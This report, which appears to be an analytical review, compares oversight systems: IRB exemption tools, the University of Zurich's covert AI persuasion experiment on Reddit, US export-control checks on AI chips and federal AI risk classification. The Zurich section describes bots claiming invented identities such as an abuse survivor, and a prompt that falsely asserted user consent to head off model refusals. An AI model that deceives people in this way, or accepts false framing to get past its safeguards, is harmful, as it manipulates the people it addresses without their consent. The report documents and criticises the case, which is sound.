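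The boards read the same text but assigned what amounted to different risk tiers. Seven boards are a small sample, and putting an education study in too high a tier mainly wastes time. Still, the result suggests that better descriptions won't produce consistent tiers unless reviewers also agree on where the boundaries lie.

### When researchers exempt themselves

Exemption is the closest thing in research ethics to the brokerage's Express path. In 2011, OHRP advised that the regulations let researchers decide for themselves whether a study was exempt, as long as they decided accurately. Between 2014 and 2017, the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of federal agencies and research institutions that tries to reduce paperwork, ran a pilot to test whether researchers could do this accurately. It built what Temple University's *IRB Wizard* describes as "a relatively short smart form",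 which gave a decision based on researchers' answers about their study.

The pilot covered 542 studies at ten universities. Researchers put each study through the form, and the university's IRB judged it independently. The form took less than 15 minutes on average. It fully processed 264 studies, and its decision matched the IRB's in 81% of them. The tool's developers reported these results in the Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research*.

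The developers suggest that agreement might have been as high as 94%. This figure counts as agreements at least 10 cases in which a university was stricter than the federal rules, and up to 23 in which researchers misunderstood the categories. Counting the university cases is fair, and doing only that gives agreement of about 85%. The misunderstandings shouldn't count as agreements, at least for judging self-assessment, because misunderstanding the question is one of the main ways a requester's self-assessment can go wrong.

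The 264 were also the easier cases. The form had flagged about 30% of all the studies for features such as child participants or a researcher who taught the people being studied. It flagged another 120 because the answers suggested that the researcher was struggling with the official definitions of "research" or "human subjects". Sending such cases to a person is good design, but these 120 made up more than a fifth of the studies, and the two terms are the most basic on the form.

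The developers don't report which way the roughly 50 disagreements went, which matters more for safety than how many there were. If the form exempted a study that the IRB wanted to review, the study may have skipped a review it needed. An unnecessary review only takes up some of a reviewer's time. The IRB's decisions aren't a perfect standard, given how the seven boards split over the WISE Trial.

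The pilot did reveal one serious gap. The form didn't screen properly for studies that collected sensitive information, such as details of crimes or drug use, together with details that could identify people. The developers added questions about this, moved the disqualifying questions to the beginning and explained the definitions more fully. These changes don't help if researchers give false answers. Researchers who use Iowa State University's *Exempt Review Wizard* (2024) must answer every question accurately for the tool to work, and nobody on the team may have a conflict of interest related to the study.

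### Why there is still no failure rate

In 2011 Abbott and Grady published a systematic review of the empirical research on IRBs, subtitled "What we know and what we still need to learn". The University of Pennsylvania recommends it as a starting point on how to evaluate IRBs. According to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), neither FDA nor OHRP had assessed how well IRB reviews protect people, partly because nobody had a validated way to measure it.

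FDA and OHRP oversee about 2,300 boards in the United States and inspect some of them to see whether they follow the regulations. FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021, while OHRP aimed for three or four routine inspections a year. Independent boards reviewed 25% of research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021. FDA has since found that these boards made up less than 5% of those it selected for inspection, and it now plans to visit each independent board at least once every five years.

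More inspections would help, but inspections can miss a great deal. FDA had inspected Coast four times before GAO's test. Its inspectors generally spend a few days at a board and trace two or three studies through the files. They found minor faults at Coast on the first three visits and misuse of expedited review on the fourth, in 2007, after which FDA sent a warning letter. Coast promised corrections, and its board approved the gel the following year.

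GAO suggested several ways to measure effectiveness directly, including peer audits of board meetings, surveys of research participants, and mock protocols. Mock protocols would be much like the 2008 test, but testing enough boards could produce a failure rate. HHS consulted its advisory committee in 2023 and held a public meeting with experts in 2024, but adopted no new measure. GAO still closed the recommendation as implemented, because the department had brought people together to discuss the options.

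## The University of Zurich's AI experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on a Reddit debate forum without telling its members. A university ethics committee had reviewed the plan and advised them to follow the platform's rules. The advice wasn't binding, and the researchers went ahead even though the forum prohibited undisclosed AI. The forum's moderators also accuse them of changing the study after the review without going back to the committee, which is plausible but unproven.

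### What the committee reviewed

In April 2024, the ethics committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed a project on whether AI could "reduce polarization in value-based political discourse", according to the university's statement in Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). The project contained four studies, and only one of them involved AI bots, as Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports. The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging" and gave the researchers three pieces of advice:

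- justify the chosen approach better;
- inform participants as much as possible; and
- comply fully with the platform's rules.

The university told 404 Media that such assessments are recommendations with no legal force, and that researchers are responsible for carrying out their own projects (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). A US board's decisions, by contrast, are binding.

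The last piece of advice ruled out the study that the team went on to run, because the forum, r/ChangeMyView, doesn't allow undisclosed AI, and the researchers later said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. If the committee meant what it wrote, it was in effect advising against any covert study on this forum, and it should have said so. It may not have known which forum the team would use. The university's description, in The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025), mentions only chatbots in "online forums and subreddits" (subreddits are Reddit's individual forums). But a reviewer could have asked for the name and read the rules in a few minutes.

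The application may have been vague on other points too. The moderators report in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that the researchers had mentioned a provision for group applications, which lets a team apply for several studies before it has fully defined each one. This could be a reasonable way to save paperwork if each study returned to the committee once its details were settled, but otherwise the committee is reviewing an unfinished plan.

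### What ran on the forum

On r/ChangeMyView, which has nearly four million members, someone posts an opinion and others argue against it. The poster awards a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind, which gave the researchers a ready-made measure of persuasion.

The researchers' anonymous draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes a largely automatic process. Software filtered out posts that needed recent knowledge to answer and assigned the rest at random to three groups. It generated 16 candidate replies to each post, and a language model chose among them in a knockout tournament. A semi-automated account then posted the winning reply after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes.

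| Group | Basis of the reply | Share that won a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post alone | 17% | 12–23% |
| Personalised | The post and the poster's inferred traits | 18% | 13–25% |
| Community-aligned | A model trained on earlier winning comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human members | Ordinary comments, for comparison | 3% | 2–3% |

For the personalised group, the researchers used another model to guess the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their last 100 posts and comments. In the model's instructions, which 404 Media reproduced, they falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and told it not to worry about ethics or privacy. They presumably added this so that the model wouldn't refuse. If so, the claim of consent worked much like GAO's false claim that FDA had cleared the gel.

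The profiling seems to have gained the researchers very little. Personalised comments won deltas at almost the same rate as generic ones, and their confidence intervals overlap almost completely. Nobody could have known that beforehand, but a committee that required a separate justification for the profiling might have told the team to try generic comments first.

Some comments also claimed invented identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one from an account that said it was a male survivor of statutory rape, another that discussed the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man", and a third that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The planned prompts allowed the model to "make up a persona", as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*.

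Such claims were common. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to label 1,532 comments that the moderators had released, from 33 accounts, and found that 43% included a claim of first-person identity or experience. The figure is rough and includes claims about jobs or nationality as well as trauma.

Counts of the comments vary. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments, so the released archive is incomplete. The researchers' draft, written before the experiment ended, reports 1,061 posts that received a comment. They analysed only 478 of these because they excluded deleted posts.

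### Did the team change the study after the review?

The moderators allege that the committee had authorised "values based arguments", and that the researchers switched to personalised ones during the experiment without first consulting the committee. The team's own draft describes its use of personalised arguments, so the dispute is about whether the committee had agreed to them.

The project's title and the comments give the moderators' account some support. The comments range well beyond political values. One in Jaidka and Ahmed's paper, for example, defends Costco's chicken. But the title covered four studies, and the bot study's part of the application may have been broad enough to include almost anything. The university's statements to 404 Media, Retraction Watch and The Washington Post don't address the alleged switch. In a reply reported by The Washington Post, the researchers maintained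 that the committee had reviewed and approved their approach and had accepted that prior consent was impractical. Comparing the April 2024 application with the experiment that ran would probably settle the question.

If the moderators are right, the study went beyond its approved data as well as its approved purpose, because the team began analyzing the Reddit histories of people who had only posted an opinion. If the application was vague, the problem is arguably worse, because a rule requiring approval for changes can work only if the approved description is specific enough for a change to contradict it.

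The study's relationship to the university also changed. This is better documented, though it rests on the university's word. The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher left in September 2024, before starting the study, and that no Zurich researchers or students were involved while it ran. It concluded that the researchers were responsible. Yet when the team wrote to the moderators in March 2025, it cited the university's approval, number 24.04.01. The moderators could not have known that the university would later distance itself from the project. An approved AI agent can lose its owner in the same way when the employee who requested it changes jobs, while its entry in the company directory still looks valid.

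### The defence and the investigation

The researchers argued that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. People behave differently when they know that someone is trying to persuade them, and a real propagandist wouldn't warn them. The moderators answered that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone. That method is less realistic, because nobody in the old discussions can reply to the model, but it avoids most of the harm.

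The researchers also said that one of them had read every comment before it was posted, to make sure it wasn't harmful. There is no independent confirmation of this, but it is believable, since the accounts together posted only about 15 comments a day. If it is true, it isn't very reassuring, because a member of the team read the comment from an account posing as a rape survivor and let it through. That researcher evidently didn't count a false claim of abuse as harmful, and had an interest in the experiment continuing.

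This is a problem for intake forms that treat human review as a sign of low risk. The Zurich team could truthfully have answered No to the autonomy question on the brokerage's form.

The university at first defended the work. In its reply to the moderators' complaint, it said the project yielded important insights, the risks were "minimal", and suppressing publication would be disproportionate. It also said that a careful investigation had taken place, the principal investigator had received a formal warning, and the committee had no power to stop publication. Outside researchers were much harsher. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University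 worried about the forum, because members who suspect one another of being bots have less reason to argue in good faith.

The moderators told the forum about the experiment on 26 April 2025, about six weeks after the researchers had contacted them. The experiment was already over, so the outcry that followed couldn't stop it. Reddit banned the accounts and announced "formal legal demands". Within days the researchers had decided not to publish, and they later apologised.

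The university then promised a second, more detailed investigation. It also said the committee would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments began, but it didn't say the committee's advice would become binding. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that she had not opened a formal investigation and first needed to establish whether the university or the individuals were responsible. In their June 2026 account, Jaidka and Ahmed mention no sanction except the formal warning and report no findings from the second investigation. The warning seems inconsistent with the university's claim that it was not responsible for the study, although the principal investigator and the lead researcher who left may be different people.

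### Where the experiment could have been stopped

The simplest safeguard would have been to make the advice about the platform's rules a condition of approval. The team would then have had to ask the moderators for permission. The moderators say they would have refused, though they told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them beforehand, and pointed to a list of studies in which the forum had taken part.

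The other two pieces of advice would have been hard to enforce as written. If the researchers thought it impossible to inform participants beforehand, they could still say that they had informed them "as much as possible". Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, suggested firmer conditions in the Horizons interview *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). Hurst would have required the moderators' authorisation, and a debriefing afterwards that let participants withdraw their data. The committee could have checked whether the researchers had the moderators' written permission.

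Hurst also admitted that a reviewer might not have foreseen an AI posing as a trauma therapist or a victim of abuse. Reviewers wouldn't need to foresee this if the form asked whether the system will claim to be a person or to have had experiences it never had. The prompts included "make up a persona", so an honest applicant would have had to say yes. Hurst thought the therapist persona would probably have taken the study out of the low-risk category.

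Zurich's review system was advisory, so the researchers, who most wanted the experiment to happen, made the final decision about the risk to forum members. Giving the reviewers binding power wouldn't have been enough by itself, since Coast's board had that power and still approved the gel.

A rule requiring another review when the study changed would have helped if it named the changes that mattered. US rules forbid researchers from changing an approved study before the review board agrees, except to remove an immediate danger to participants. For the Zurich study, a committee could have required another review if the team added a new source of personal data or a new way of persuading people, or if the lead researcher left. But such a rule depends on the team reporting its own changes, and a team that had already ignored advice about the platform's rules might have ignored this rule too.

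A check of the live accounts wouldn't have had that weakness. If 43% of the comments claimed an identity, a committee member who read just five at random had about a 94% chance of seeing at least one such claim:

1 − 0.571⁵ ≈ 0.94

Even a mild claim to have a job or a nationality would have been enough to prompt a question, since a language model has neither. Checking one system's output for this problem is far easier than auditing the hypothetical firm's cleared proposals, because the problem appeared in a large share of that output.

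The researchers told the forum that they had launched 34 accounts and that Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks, hiding their posts from everyone else. The team continued with the other 13. If the committee had required the team to report any action Reddit took against the accounts, the study should have come back for review by mid-December 2024, about three months before it ended.

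The Zurich case can't show how often researchers change approved studies without permission. Nor can the letters that OHRP, the US regulator, sends to institutions that have broken its rules. Its investigations often start with a complaint or a reported incident, so the institutions that receive letters aren't representative. A university could estimate its own rate by choosing approved studies at random and comparing the protocols with the consent forms, recruitment messages and data that the researchers actually used.

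## US export licensing and checks on end use

A US company that wants to sell sensitive goods abroad has to find out who will use them and for what, and the government sometimes sends an inspector to check the answer. Roughly a fifth to a third of recent inspections have had unfavorable results. Officials mostly inspect exports they already suspect, so this rate is not an estimate of the share of all exports that end up in the wrong hands.

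The State Department licenses exports of weapons and other defence goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. These include the advanced chips used to train AI models. Smugglers have tried hard to get these chips into China. Sending goods to a user, place or purpose other than the declared one is called diversion.

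### From classification to inspection

Suppose a data-centre company in Malaysia orders AI servers from an American manufacturer. The manufacturer first classifies the servers by comparing their specifications with the Commerce Control List, which gives each type of sensitive item a code. The code and the destination largely determine whether the manufacturer needs a licence. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required one since 19 November 2026 for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. BIS cited the risk of diversion, and it exempts qualifying buyers with US headquarters.

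Next, the manufacturer checks the names of everyone in the deal against government lists. The main one is the Entity List, which covers foreign organisations that BIS considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. The Unverified List covers companies that BIS has tried to verify but couldn't.

The buyer then states in writing what the servers are for, who will use them and where. BIS publishes a list of warning signs, such as a buyer whose line of business doesn't fit the product, or a freight company named as the final destination. As the exporter, the manufacturer must resolve any warning sign it sees before shipping, and if it deliberately avoids learning about a problem, it is treated as having known. The analyst at the brokerage had no such duty, since she could answer "Not sure" and leave the matter to the reviewers.

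If the deal needs a licence, the manufacturer applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. A licence can carry conditions, for example that the buyer must report where the servers are or must not resell them. It covers only the transaction described in the application, so a new user or purpose needs new permission.

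Finally, officials may carry out an end-use check, which is a visit to see whether the declared party is using, or would use, the goods for the declared purpose. BIS completed 1,840 of these checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year ending September 2025. Only 54 took place before BIS decided on a licence, fewer than one for every 500 applications, so BIS almost always decides on the basis of documents. The other 1,786 took place after the goods had shipped.

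The visiting officer recommends one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the buyer is following the rules and the licence. "Unfavorable" means there are signs of a violation, such as diversion. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't complete the check, perhaps because the buyer wouldn't cooperate or the officer couldn't find the company.

### What the checks find

The State Department checks the end use of defence goods through a programme called Blue Lantern. Just under a third of its cases had an unfavourable result in fiscal 2021, according to *Defense Export Checks Find More Problems*, a summary of the department's annual report by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The firm's later summaries show that the rate was still under a third in 2022 (*Defense Export Checks Find Rate of Problems Holding Steady*) and over a third in 2024 (*Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*,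 which also gives the 2025 figures).

| Blue Lantern | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks begun | 292 | More than 390 |
| Countries | 70 | 82 |
| Cases closed | 341 | More than 350 |
| Unfavourable | More than a third | 27% |
| *Main reasons:* | | |
| Refusal to cooperate | 32 | 55 |
| Unreliable party or damaging information about it | 27 | 29 |
| Order or receipt of goods not confirmed | 10 | 20 |
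| Existence of the party not confirmed | 1 | 9 |
| No secure storage | 11 | 5 |

Few of these reasons prove diversion. A buyer that refuses to cooperate may be hiding something or simply object to a visit from a foreign official. A buyer without secure storage may still have every item it bought.

The number of unfavourable cases fell from at least 114 to about 95, while the number of times officials gave one of these five reasons rose from 81 to 118. A case can have several reasons, but it is still odd that the two figures moved in opposite directions. The department may have changed how it recorded them, in which case part of the improvement could come from that change.

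*Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, has the best published breakdown of the department's end-use checks. It covers 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) denies applications to send high-risk goods to either country, so its staff concentrate on exports that might reach them through other countries.

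| Fiscal year | Favourable | Unfavourable | Unverified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 143 | 2 | 29 | 174 |
| 2023 | 401 | 36 | 65 | 502 |
| Both | 544 | 38 | 94 | 676 |

Commerce's unfavourable rate of 5.6% isn't directly comparable with State's 27%, because State counts a refusal to cooperate as unfavourable, while Commerce would generally call it unverified. If Commerce's unverified checks are counted as unfavourable, its rate rises to 19.5%. An organisation that audits its AI agents will also have to decide how to count agents whose logs it can't get. Leaving them out would make the results look much better than they are.

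### Why the rates don't measure diversion

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 100,000 exports a year, and that officials visit the 350 most suspicious and find problems with 95, an unfavourable rate of 27%. That rate would be the same whether officials missed about 100 diversions among the 99,650 exports they didn't visit (0.1%) or about 3,000 (3%).

Changes in the rate are hard to interpret too. Between 2022 and 2023, the unfavourable rate in the Russia-related checks rose from 1.1% to 7.2%. More goods may have been diverted to Russia, or BIS may have become better at choosing which shipments to check. The fall in Blue Lantern's rate to 27% could likewise mean that buyers behaved better or that officials checked less suspicious ones.

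The regional figures suggest that the unfavourable rate depends heavily on which cases are chosen for checks. In one year the rate fell from 41% to 22% in Europe and from 40% to 10% in sub-Saharan Africa, and it rose from 17% to 50% in South and Central Asia. Buyers' conduct is unlikely to have changed that much in a year. South and Central Asia also accounted for only 4% of the checks begun in 2025, or about 16, so a few cases could change its rate substantially.

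Another problem with targeted checks is that officials learn mainly about the dangers they already suspect. The State Department uses a watch list of about 295,000 names to flag licence applications for possible checks, and it adds to the list after unfavourable results. This is a sensible use of scarce inspectors, but officials don't visit types of buyer that nobody suspects, so the records contain no evidence against them. An analyst, or a model trained on the records, could easily treat the absence of findings as a sign that those buyers are safe.

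If BIS recorded why it chose each end-use check, it could work out how often each warning sign led to a real problem and drop the useless ones. The Office of Inspector General found that specialists hadn't kept records of their analysis. Most of those interviewed didn't say that they used the bureau's targeting guidelines, and one wasn't familiar with them. One specialist searched transactions from the previous 12 months, while another went back up to five years. None had carried out a risk assessment for their region.

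Some randomly chosen visits would help with the rest of the problem, as random audits would for an organisation's cleared agents. If officials visited 300 randomly chosen exports and found nothing wrong, they could be fairly confident that the true problem rate was below 1%. This would be expensive, since most visits would be to honest companies, and BIS might reasonably limit random visits to categories such as AI servers. The result would also depend on inspectors recognising a problem when they saw one, and the case of the Super Micro servers casts doubt on whether they would.

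A law passed in August 2025 requires the Commerce Department to report to Congress each year on end-use checks and licence applications involving companies on the Entity List and a similar list of military users, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025). These reports will help lawmakers oversee the bureau, but they cover companies it already distrusts.

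### Checks that nobody made

A well-chosen check is useless unless someone carries it out. Between fiscal 2020 and 2024, BIS selected 642 of about 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a check after shipment, or one in 14,600. The low rate isn't necessarily a failing, since most exports are presumably harmless. But the bureau didn't keep track of the exports it had selected, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026).

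The auditors found 99 of the 642 checks still open months or years later. Nobody had carried out 23 of them. Most of the other 76 had taken place, but staff hadn't rated the results and sent them to a supervisor, and half of those cases had been open for more than a year. As a result, staff failed to start a preliminary investigation in five cases and to put the Chinese companies on a watch list in 13. A company that had done badly in a check could therefore apply for more goods without the extra scrutiny the check should have triggered.

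The cause was that the bureau's case system can't send reminders. Supervisors had to open each record to see whether it was overdue, and managers learned of the backlog only from the auditors. BIS agreed to improve its monitoring and plans to replace the system. Anyone who keeps a register of AI agents can avoid this problem with little effort by having the register automatically show overdue reviews to someone who has to act on them.

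Staffing is a longer-standing problem. A 2025 GAO review found that BIS hadn't made a long-term workforce plan since 2016, although its workload had grown considerably (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says*, 2025). Officials blamed volatile budgets. GAO's *Export Controls*, a separate review of firearms exports, found that staffing gaps, limited training and potentially conflicting duties hampered the bureau's monitoring of how buyers used the guns. BIS says it has greatly increased its enforcement staff in 2026.

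Foreign governments can also keep inspectors out. US officers need the cooperation of China's commerce ministry to visit a company there. In October 2022 BIS announced that if a government blocked a check for 60 days, the bureau would start moving the company to the Unverified List, and after another 60 days could move it to the Entity List. Checks selected in China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal 2022 to 238 in 2023, then fell to 174. The threat probably helped, although China also lifted its pandemic restrictions during those months. The policy is hard on a company whose government blocks the check, but without it any government could protect a dishonest buyer by refusing visits. An organisation could apply a similar rule to AI agents and suspend approval when reviewers can't access the logs.

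### The Super Micro servers

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, an American maker of AI servers, in what BIS calls the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. Wally Liaw was a co-founder and board member, Steven Chang was a general manager in Taiwan, and Willy Sun was an outside broker. The following account comes from the indictment, as summarised in the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, and much of it remains alleged.

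The declared buyer and end user was a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1. It bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. Super Micro often assembled them in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to Company-1. Company-1 then had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and ship them to China, though nobody had a licence to send them there. At least $510 million worth went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

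The false statements about the end user were aimed first at Super Micro's own compliance team, which had to approve the sales. The team became suspicious as Company-1's orders grew, and it put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds, and Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor. He also allegedly helped to produce false leases showing that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. The compliance team was right to check whether Company-1 had the space, but it relied on information from people who wanted the sale.

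In August 2025 the team's auditors counted 2,107 servers at a warehouse, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Prosecutors say these were non-working replicas and the real servers were already in China. In December, Sun and another broker prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded the two using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. Sun then allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm.

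The Justice Department didn't say in its announcement what first alerted investigators, so the case can't be credited to any one check. The company audit seems to have failed, and prosecutors haven't said whether the dummies fooled the Commerce inspectors. But the inspection still helped, because the alleged smugglers were filmed preparing for it in a way that is very hard to explain innocently. Requests from Fox and Argus, two of the ethics boards that GAO tried to deceive, had a similar effect, because a fake company would have struggled to invent the documents they asked for.

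An auditor could have exposed the dummy servers by switching on a few at random, because they didn't work, whatever was on their stickers. Someone could also have asked the electricity supplier how much power Company-1 was using, since billions of dollars' worth of AI servers use an enormous amount. Reviewers of AI agents make the auditors' mistake if they check agents against a register without running any of them.

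Sun is the only one of the three defendants who has been convicted. He pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, as AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports. A judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang hasn't appeared in court. Super Micro isn't a defendant and said in August that its current senior leaders hadn't known about the scheme, as Constantin reported in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

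### New companies and hidden owners

Screening names against a list catches only the names already on it, so the easiest way to evade the screening is to use a new or obscure company.

Prosecutors in Florida allege that smugglers bought chips through Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa that never took part in a real-estate transaction. The company would have passed any check against the Entity List. According to the Justice Department, the group sent 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025, and law enforcement disrupted two further shipments. AI chips plainly don't fit an estate agent's business, and the supplier might have been expected to notice, but prosecutors say he was part of the conspiracy.

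In another case, two people allegedly set up a company, ALX Solutions, shortly after BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Extended Prison Time Possible for Illegal Exports to China*. The company received payments from firms in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese firm in January 2024. The Justice Department alleges that ALX shipped goods under a false label in December 2024. The company never applied for a licence. The payments were better evidence than the label because they showed who was paying for the goods.

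A Houston network allegedly disguised Nvidia chips by replacing their labels with those of an invented brand, "Sandkyan", in a scheme to smuggle at least $160 million worth, according to Bloomberg's *US Detains Two Men Accused of Smuggling Nvidia AI Gear to China* (2025). By the time of the report, one company owner in the network had pleaded guilty, and two other men had been charged but not convicted.

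Listed companies can also buy through their subsidiaries. BIS has traditionally treated a separately incorporated subsidiary as a different company, so restrictions on a listed parent didn't automatically apply to it. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. It suspended this rule in November 2025, after a trade truce with China, and the rule is still suspended as of December 2026. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) extended it to 10 January 2027.

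If the rule returns, exporters will have to trace who owns their customers, which can be difficult when the owners use several layers of companies. A listed firm could also avoid the rule by keeping its share of a company at 49%. Even so, the rule would make evasion harder than it is now, when a listed firm can often get around the restrictions by registering a subsidiary.

The new licence requirement for Malaysia and its neighbours may have a related gap because it exempts US-headquartered buyers. Some Chinese-owned companies in the United States have leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to a CBS News investigation described in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). How much the exemption helps such companies will depend on which buyers BIS accepts as qualifying.

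A Chinese company can also use chips that are outside China, since its engineers can access them over the internet. An inspector who visited the Malaysian data centre would find every server in place and might well give it a favourable rating. The November rule therefore requires a licence when a data centre provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. To enforce it, BIS will need to examine customer accounts and usage records. A review of an AI agent's code and permissions can miss scope creep in the same way that a site inspection can miss remote use.

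### What licensing still achieves

Smugglers get around these checks, but doing so takes money, work and accomplices. The alleged Super Micro scheme needed a front company, rented warehouses, false leases, repackaging and thousands of dummy servers. Each extra person involved might also talk, and Sun's plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask. These burdens evidently weren't enough to stop a scheme worth $2.5 billion. They probably deter many people with less money at stake, though nobody can count the smugglers who didn't try.

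Licensing also makes lying risky in itself, because once a buyer has declared an end user in writing, prosecutors can show that the declaration was false without proving what anyone did with the chips in China. In one smaller case, a court sentenced a man to six months of home confinement for filing false export documents as part of an operation that smuggled stolen vehicles. A company can use specific answers on an intake form in the same way, by comparing them with what the requester built.

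BIS reports 65 criminal convictions and about $108 million in civil penalties in fiscal 2025. The convictions include one for conspiracy to distribute heroin and fentanyl, in a case that involved sending drones to Mexico. Nearly 90% of the civil penalties came from a single $95 million settlement with Cadence Design Systems, which had exported chip-design software and hardware to listed Chinese organisations. These figures show that BIS can punish a large company, but they don't measure how much diversion it catches.

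Punishment is also often slow. BIS opened 290 cases related to Russia and Belarus during the period the inspector general examined and closed only seven of them. The auditors noted that an investigation generally takes four to five years, by which time the goods have long since left the country.

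## How US federal agencies classify their own AI uses

US federal agencies decide for themselves which of their AI uses are "high-impact". This classification determines which safeguards a use needs and which questions the agency must answer about it in a public inventory. Researchers traced 272 uses that agencies had placed in the riskiest categories in 2024. By 2025 the agencies had lowered the rating of 44 of them, about one in six, usually giving no reason or only a stock sentence. Some of these changes were probably correct, but the public records rarely show which.

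The brokerage's analyst answered factual questions, and software worked out her risk tier. A federal agency chooses its own tier.

### What a high-impact rating requires

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules. The current ones are in M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum from its director, Russell Vought, titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, people's rights, their access to jobs or public services, or their safety.

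Whether a use is high-impact depends largely on whether the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision. Software that scores job applicants clearly meets the definition if a manager rejects the lowest-scoring third without reading their applications, but probably doesn't if she reads every application and glances at the score afterwards. Under M-25-21, a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

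For a high-impact use, the agency must:

- test the AI before deployment;
- complete an impact assessment, with a review by someone who didn't help develop the system;
- monitor the AI and train its operators;
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- offer affected people a human review and an appeal, when appropriate; and
- take feedback from users and the public.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to do this or stop using the AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to answer the inventory's nine questions about safeguards only for uses that are both high-impact and fully deployed.

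An agency that can't meet a requirement may still be able to keep using the AI. Its Chief AI Officer can waive a safeguard that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must make this decision personally, base it on a written risk assessment of that system, report it to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. Agencies also had to publish a summary of each waiver by 3 April 2026. The officer can also certify the use as a pilot of limited scale and duration, which exempts it from the minimum safeguards.

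An agency faces less paperwork if it decides that a use isn't high-impact than if it admits that a high-impact use lacks a safeguard. OMB presumes that 15 categories of use are high-impact, including medical diagnosis, hiring and predictions of reoffending. To overturn the presumption, an "appropriate agency official" only has to notify the Chief AI Officer in writing.

This may be one reason waivers are rare. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that the Department of Energy was one of the few agencies with a waiver in use. The waiver covered a document-search tool that the department had rated not high-impact anyway.

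### What changed between the two memoranda

M-25-21 replaced the Biden administration's M-24-10, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Top categories | Rights-impacting, safety-impacting or both | High-impact |
| Who can overturn a presumption | Chief AI Officer, personally | An appropriate agency official |
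| What that takes | Risk assessment of the system and its context | Written notice to the Chief AI Officer |
| When OMB receives the decision | Within 30 days | On request |
| Deadline for safeguards | 1 December 2024, with extensions of up to a year | 3 April 2026 |

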